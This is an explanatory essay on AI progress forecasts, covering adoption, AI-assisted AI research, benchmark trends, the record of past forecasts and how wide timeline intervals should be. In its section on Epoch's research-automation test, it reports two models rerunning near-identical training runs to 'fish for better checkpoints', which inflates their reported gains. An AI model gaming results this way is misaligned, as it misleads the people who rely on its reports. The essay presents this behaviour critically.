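An organisation that wants to use AI for more than occasional questions has to connect it to its own records, software and rules. This is customised IT work, in which the typical project finishes on budget but a few cost many times their estimates. That pattern comes from software projects that ended by 2014, so AI adoption may turn out differently, but it still requires fitting a system to each customer.

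Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, but the result shows that the best score on an index doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

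Ord compares a highly intelligent new AI system to a very bright graduate, who still lacks practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. He thinks the system might need six months to 20 years to reach the level of senior staff, depending on the job. Trial and error is expensive in many of these jobs. An AI system can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and check each answer, but nobody will let it run thousands of cafés at a loss to learn how to make a profit.

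Better models reach every customer at once, unlike a repair to one company's database, which helps only that company. Adoption therefore combines a standard product that improves quickly with local work that improves slowly. If adoption follows the same path as wind farms, where turbines got cheaper but the rest of the project did not, better models will make less and less difference to how long it takes.

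Slow adoption delays some AI milestones but not others. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could exist for years before most companies used it. A milestone such as a doubling of economic growth would come only after they had adopted it.

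### AI that helps build AI

Chip makers have long used computers to design chips, but computers never did much of the research behind new generations of chips. AI systems have begun doing research on their own successors, although it is hard to measure how much they speed up that research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the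 code that serves models to users.

In October, the agents also did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. This measures activity, and more activity doesn't necessarily produce more science. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets OpenAI's charts as showing that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off while the use of agents has risen about tenfold since July. One person's reading of some charts is weak evidence, and agents could help by improving the choice of experiments rather than their number. But we would expect this pattern if computing power limited how many experiments researchers can run.

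eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. The company's computing power had grown substantially as well, so the record can't show how much the agents contributed.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

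The true figure could be quite different. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. There was no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic's cuts stop outsiders from checking much of the reasoning. METR's staff did see the evidence, though, and METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models.

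In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

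The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may refer to different models, and a speed-up could have started between them. But the October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it included measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview, and an AI company benefits from appearing to be ahead.

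*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen that technique.

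GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch corrected for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Picking the best of several runs, like choosing the lowest of several cost estimates, gives a figure that is too favorable, even if the new method does nothing. Someone has to check each reported gain, which uses some of the time the agents save.

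Two newer models had probably seen the human technique during training, and they still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Their comparison is demanding because they chose a human project that had succeeded. Other groups presumably tried to improve post-training and failed, and a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen short. The test is good evidence that these models couldn't replace a successful research group, though it covers only one invention. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, since agents can speed up people's work without being able to do all of it.

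Mistakes can spread through AI-generated research too. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI found and corrected these problems far faster than a builder could replace a faulty foundation.

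Better AI speeds up AI research, which makes both kinds of surprise larger. Suppose a new method improves models by 10%, which speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is about 20%, twice the original improvement. A setback grows in the same way. If each gain led to another at least as large, the total would grow without limit, much like delays that keep spreading through a construction schedule. Ord thinks such an explosion is credible but probably won't happen, because research may get harder as quickly as AI gets better at it. Chip research, for example, has become harder, with each doubling of density requiring more researchers than the last.

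### How the parts combine

When research needs several kinds of work, the slowest can limit how much it helps to speed up the others. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 60 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The project now takes 46 days, with 6 for the agents' part and 40 for the part people do. If the agents become a hundred times as fast, it still takes almost 41 days, and people's work takes up nearly all of that time, compared with 40% originally.

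Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes a similar point about OpenAI's researchers, whose remaining work will increasingly be tasks that are hard to automate. This may explain how agents can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its overall progress much. It also means that a breakthrough on one hard task can have a surprisingly large effect if that task was holding up the rest of the work.

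FRI's definition of AGI is similar, because it requires a system to do well in every non-physical occupation. A system with an independent 99% chance of reaching the standard in each of 100 occupations would have only a 37% chance of reaching it in all of them. In practice, the chances would be far from independent, since one general improvement can help with many jobs. But a single occupation in which AI learns slowly could delay the milestone for years without delaying most of AI's practical uses.

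The slowest part matters less if progress elsewhere can replace it. A rough measure of what a developer can train is

effective computing power = computing power × algorithmic efficiency,

where doubling either factor has the same effect. If late data centres leave a company with half the computing power it planned for, algorithms that are twice as efficient make up the loss. Astral Codex Ten put the improvement in algorithms at about 200% a year, which means that efficiency triples annually. At that rate, doubling it takes about seven and a half months. The company would be late by that much if its computing power stopped growing, and by less if it kept growing.

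A late data centre should delay AI by less than its own delay, because better algorithms can partly replace the missing computing power. A utility has no comparable way to make up for an unfinished reactor with better ideas. But researchers need computing power to find and test new algorithms, so a severe shortage would slow the research that was supposed to compensate for it. It could also limit how many people can use a model, even one trained on time.

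Delays caused by safety findings are harder to work around. So far, companies responding to such findings have mostly stopped only their own work, leaving rivals free to continue. Ortutay reports that Amodei has proposed letting the government block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule could stop every American developer at once, so having many of them would no longer protect the field from delay. More efficient algorithms wouldn't get around the rule either, because it would depend on what a model can do, not on how much computing power was used to train it.

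## Has AI progress come earlier or later than forecast?

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions, partly depending on what people were forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on mathematics problems and exam questions. A few years earlier, car makers had promised self-driving vehicles much sooner than they could deliver them. Forecasts of test scores, working products and scenarios of the future can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to look at them separately.

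### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR gives AI agents software tasks and compares their results with how long the same tasks take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to each agent's results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

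Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. FRI reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Some of the surprise came from the timing of the announcement. A measurement takes METR at least one or two weeks, so it was probably already testing the model while panellists were answering. But the experts had also forecast slow growth. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies doubling about every seven months, METR's original estimate, published in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, points out that models released since 2024 had been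 doubling their horizons every three to four months. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours.

The experts had reason to be cautious. The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. But the panellists were even more cautious about the next milestone. The median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster's date was 2028, and the public's was 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it used to, it would grow from May's result to eight hours in early 2027.

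Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it added much longer tasks. That same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes well before the LEAP survey, so this easier stretch can't explain the recent growth in their time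 horizons.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of when AI will do a week's work therefore start from a less certain horizon than METR's precise figures suggest.

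### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and by spring 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

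A simple forecast for comparison extends the trend in the odds of solving a problem. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 38% means about 1 to 1.6, so the odds had grown nearly twelvefold in eight or nine months. At that rate, the score in September would have been between 70% and 80%. The actual score was well above that, but the benchmark had also changed. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch revised it in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43, of which two are public and don't count towards the main score. (A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41.) Removing problems could have raised or lowered the scores, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

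OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't suggest this, since it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had kept back. The samples are small, but a model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

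### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: its own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well the curves predicted later results.

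Progress on the first three measures had sped up. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves fit nearly as well, so the analysis is better evidence that progress accelerated than of how fast it will continue.

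WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Developers have also concentrated less on this kind of work than on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may be much weaker in work that is harder to check. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

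According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, the capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Two years at the new rate produce as much progress as 3.8 years at the old one. By the spring of 2026, reasoning models had therefore put progress almost two years ahead of a forecast that extended the earlier trend.

It is less clear whether progress sped up again in late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast. METR attributed most of that change to AI helping with research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives a simpler explanation, which is that each company may have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning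 for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change at the time.

If nostalgebraist is right, the second acceleration is a delayed repeat of the first and gives little reason to expect a third. The public data are too sparse to settle this. METR also had internal evidence, but says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

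### Pretraining stalled, then caught up

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the model gets any further training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by 17% a year since.

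Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Like chip makers waiting for EUV, OpenAI had another way to improve its product. Pretraining probably improved less than a forecaster in 2023 would have expected, but capabilities arrived earlier.

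The recent fall may partly be delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If so, the steep slope will last only until OpenAI has caught up. Thirteen models are also very few for estimating two slopes and the date of the change between them.

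Some people also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact, and others worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide up text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, but possible because the sample of code is small.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which could help explain why broader measures have not changed as sharply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another hypothesis from METR's researchers, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI's usefulness is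 growing seven times as fast.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI results for the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column below shows the actual change as a percentage of the change forecasters expected.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as share of forecast |
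|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

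The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. AI clearly fell short of them only on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters had expected it to do well partly because developers were working so hard on that benchmark. The median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, though some individual forecasts were too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, RE-Bench was the question on which two of the project's staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst relative to other forecasters.

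Some of these forecasts were easier than they look because OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open. Those results raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after the announcement already knew about more than half of the year's eventual progress on both benchmarks.

The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected that, by 2030, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. A more sceptical group would probably have predicted lower scores and counted the same results as accelerants. So the survey shows that people who expected very fast progress were about right for one year. It is weaker evidence about their long-range forecasts, since those who expected such machines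 after 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions.

Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was outdated. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, but tripling even that would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Self-driving cars and the gap between scores and use

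Ford announced in August 2016 that it intended to put fully autonomous cars into commercial ride services in 2021. That October, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time, and in 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so the technology was possible by then, but only in a limited area.

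A self-driving car has to handle nearly every situation safely before its owner can remove the driver, so it is much more like a product that needs every part to work than like a benchmark. A 95% score on a benchmark would be impressive, but a car that failed on one trip in twenty would be useless as a taxi. These dates also came from companies trying to attract investors and customers, so they are weaker evidence about neutral forecasters than the LEAP survey is.

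Software avoids some of this difficulty because a person can check the result before using it, but there is still a gap between a score and useful work. METR's *Notes* describes a 2026 study of fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. If the same share applied to the best agent of 2025, which scored 81%, it would have produced acceptable fixes for only about 40% of the problems.

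Small changes to a test can also change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard software around it, but 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, so the lower score understated what the model could do. The opposite happened in cybersecurity, where the same model's score fell from 100% to 39% when a benchmark left out historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A forecaster could have been far too early or far too late depending on which version of a test the question specified.

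METR included some work in its November update that is difficult to score automatically. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch's suspicion that measured progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers.

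But real-world use has sometimes come earlier than forecast. In 2025, revenue, which is one measure of use, beat its forecast by far more than any benchmark did. Customers will pay for an AI system before it can do a whole job. Programmers bought coding agents that still made frequent mistakes because they could throw away the bad work. The record fits a narrow rule that practical uses arrive late when someone has to trust the system without checking its work. It doesn't support a general rule that capabilities arrive early and practical uses arrive late.

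### How *AI 2027* has done

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 includes enough dated predictions to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track, but that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months, but the rise took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

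AI 2027 predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

The overall grade depends heavily on how the graders combine such different results. Averaging the categories gives 58% to 66%, but the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The graders preferred the lower figures because they did not want computing power to dominate the grade. A later regrading put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, but it left out the older benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench.

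The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used, because the published graph contained an error. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters' model should have produced. The forecasters could therefore reasonably say that their model had been right, even though progress looked slow to readers who relied on the graph.

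The corrected path will be harder to match at the end of 2026, when it reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. Getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes in May would take more than five doublings in less than eight months, or about one every six weeks. Even at the recent doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach only about 12 hours.

### Dates that moved back, then forward

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original scenario and expected slower progress, says the authors moved their forecasts towards its more cautious view during 2025. By the end of December, when the AI Futures Project released a new model, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

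Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively because of METR's new measurements. Coding agents were also selling quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

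Part of the change came from a new judgement about what the goal requires, rather than from faster progress. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, this brings the forecast forward by a little over six months, about a third of the total change. The real effect was probably smaller, because the group's model lets growth speed up.

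It is too early to check any of these dates, but the revisions show how much a few months of data can change a forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in three months, although nobody completed a new generation of data centres or discovered a replacement for current methods in that time.

### Which questions people choose

The broadest early test of AI forecasts was a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 on the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no bias on average, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Graded forecasts like these are not a random sample of beliefs about AI.

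Prieto doubts this shows that AI's practical effects lag behind its scores. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the answers also came before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so they cover little of the period when AI became a large business.

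The wording of a forecast can make late events easier to detect than early ones. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. A prediction that something will happen within a year is wrong if the event comes late or never, but counts as correct whether the event comes in the first month or the twelfth. Grading such predictions will therefore reveal blockers but miss most accelerants.

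Researchers create benchmarks for abilities that current models lack but future ones might gain. They rarely build a test on which they expect scores to stay at zero for 20 years, and developers then work to raise scores on the tests that attract attention. People forecast products such as driverless taxis when companies are making ambitious promises. This difference in when people start forecasting may partly explain why benchmark scores have come earlier than forecast and products later.

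## How wide should a forecast of AI timelines be?

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone can be wrong because progress departs from its trend, because the milestone needs more or less progress than the forecaster thought, or because the trend ends. The forecast should be wide enough to allow for all three, and we can roughly quantify each.

### Turning errors in cost into errors in years

For a field with ten yearly changes on record (m = 10) and a target that is five years away if the trend continues (τ = 5), τ + τ²/m is 7.5. The typical error from Farmer and Lafond's formula is therefore √7.5, or about 2.74, times the volatility K. Dividing this error by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into years.

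For a field that improves at 0.5 a year, the line fitted to 53 technologies gives a K of 0.40. The typical error is about 1.1 in logarithms, or 2.2 years of progress. For a field that improves at 0.1 a year, the line gives a K of just under 0.1, and the typical error is 0.26, or 2.6 years of progress.

The first field improves five times as fast, but its dates are almost as uncertain because it is also more volatile. For fields on the fitted line, the typical error for a target five years away is at least 2.1 years, however fast the field improves. The error is much larger only for very slow fields, reaching 4.8 years for one that improves at 0.02 a year. Faster progress makes a particular target easier to date by bringing it closer, but it hardly improves forecasts five years ahead.

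Late errors are larger than early ones, but these figures are based on treating them as equal. If we instead calculate the chance that the faster field has reached its target by each date, the 80% interval runs from 3.0 to 9.4 years. The late end is more than twice as far from the middle as the early end.

The interval widens to about 2.6 to 13 years if we also account for autocorrelation between years (θ = 0.63, as before) and for estimating the volatility from the same ten years.

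AI's time horizons have grown more steadily than this would suggest. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The natural logarithm of the horizon therefore grew at a rate of about 1.9 a year in 2025 and 1.4 in 2024. If yearly growth always varied that little, the typical error in forecasting a target five years away would be about seven months.

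Two years are far too few to measure volatility, though, and the record follows the best model so far, so it can never fall. The fitted line is also a doubtful guide for AI, because using it means extending it well beyond the data. The fastest of its 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year.

### An unknown finish line

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI system needs before it can replace a programmer or a research team, whereas someone forecasting when solar modules will halve in price knows what price to look for.

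Suppose a milestone needs 5 to 12 more doublings of the 80% horizon, which METR reported as 3.1 hours in May 2026. Five doublings would bring the horizon to about two and a half working weeks, and twelve to more than six working years. Kokotajlo first estimated that an automated coder would need a horizon of three working years, and later changed this to one. Both estimates fall within the range, at about 10.9 and 9.3 doublings.

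If the milestone is 5 to 12 doublings away and each doubling takes 4 to 7 months, the milestone could arrive in as few as 20 months (5 × 4) or as many as 84 (12 × 7). If every value in both ranges is equally likely and the two are independent, the median is 46 months and the 80% interval runs from 30 to 66.

Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how long a horizon the milestone requires, and so how many doublings are needed to reach it. With the doubling time fixed at 5.5 months, the 80% interval still runs from 31 to 62 months. With the number of doublings fixed at 8.5, it shrinks to between 37 and 57 months. Testing more models would therefore help less than it seems, because it would improve the estimate of the doubling time but not of the required horizon.

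The starting point is also uncertain, because AI does much better on some kinds of work than on others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The two horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. At 4 to 7 months per doubling, that is roughly two to three and a half years of progress.

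AGI may not have a precise arrival date. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers climbing through it can't say exactly when they entered, but they can later agree that they are above it. Ord notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that today's best systems count as AGI. Two people could therefore watch the same events and record arrival dates several years apart.

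### When a necessary input stalls

So far the trend has continued, though not at the expected speed. But AI needs chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any of them could end the trend. Widening a single distribution to cover that possibility would also make very early dates more likely, for no good reason. Treating a stall as a separate case with its own probability works better.

Suppose the wait follows a lognormal distribution in each of two cases. If the trend continues, the median is 4 years and the 80% interval is 2 to 8 years, roughly the width that trend error and an unknown threshold produce together. If an input stalls, the median is 20 years and the 80% interval is 8 to 50 years. Both cases and the weights below are illustrative.

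| Chance that an input stalls | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 12 years |
| 30% | 2.2 years | 5.3 years | 27 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 8.0 years | 37 years |

A 30% chance of a stall adds only 1.3 years to the median but 19 years to the late end of the interval. Two forecasters with almost the same median could therefore disagree about the late end by decades just because one thinks a stall is more likely, and reporting only the median would hide that disagreement.

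The example also shows why a forecast date can keep moving later. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of a stall, and eight years pass without the milestone. A continuing trend would have had a 90% chance of reaching it by then, so the probability of a stall rises to 79%. The median remaining wait is now about ten years, almost twice as long as originally forecast, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any assumptions.

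People could also slow the trend on purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move most of their computing power from improving their models to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to improve models at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is much longer than the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day waiting period, but small compared with the delays in the stall case. A government ban that lasted for decades would cause a much longer delay. Some forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so anyone who uses them to predict actual dates has to add the chance of one.

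### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI makes AI research faster, early dates become more likely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, consider a case in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. At that rate, the pace of progress doubles every year. If it kept doubling from now on, then progress that would take T years at today's pace would take only

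log₂(1 + T × ln 2) years.

Two years of progress would take 1.3 years, four would take 1.9, and eight would take 2.7. The longest waits shrink most, because more of the progress happens after the pace has risen. The 80% interval of 2 to 8 years becomes 1.3 to 2.7 years, so a forecaster who felt sure of this acceleration could reasonably give a narrow range.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether progress will accelerate can add acceleration as a third case. With a 20% chance of acceleration, a 50% chance of a continuing trend and a 30% chance of a stall, the median is 4.5 years and the 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 27 years. Compared with the earlier example with the same chance of a stall, the early end moves by only six months, but the chance of arrival within two years rises from 7% to 16%. The late end doesn't move, because it depends almost entirely on the stall.

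In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier because METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there about 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

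Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates with several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending AI companies' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their staff gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's findings. The results span about 16 months, but that range understates the uncertainty because the methods share much of their evidence, and most of it comes from one company.

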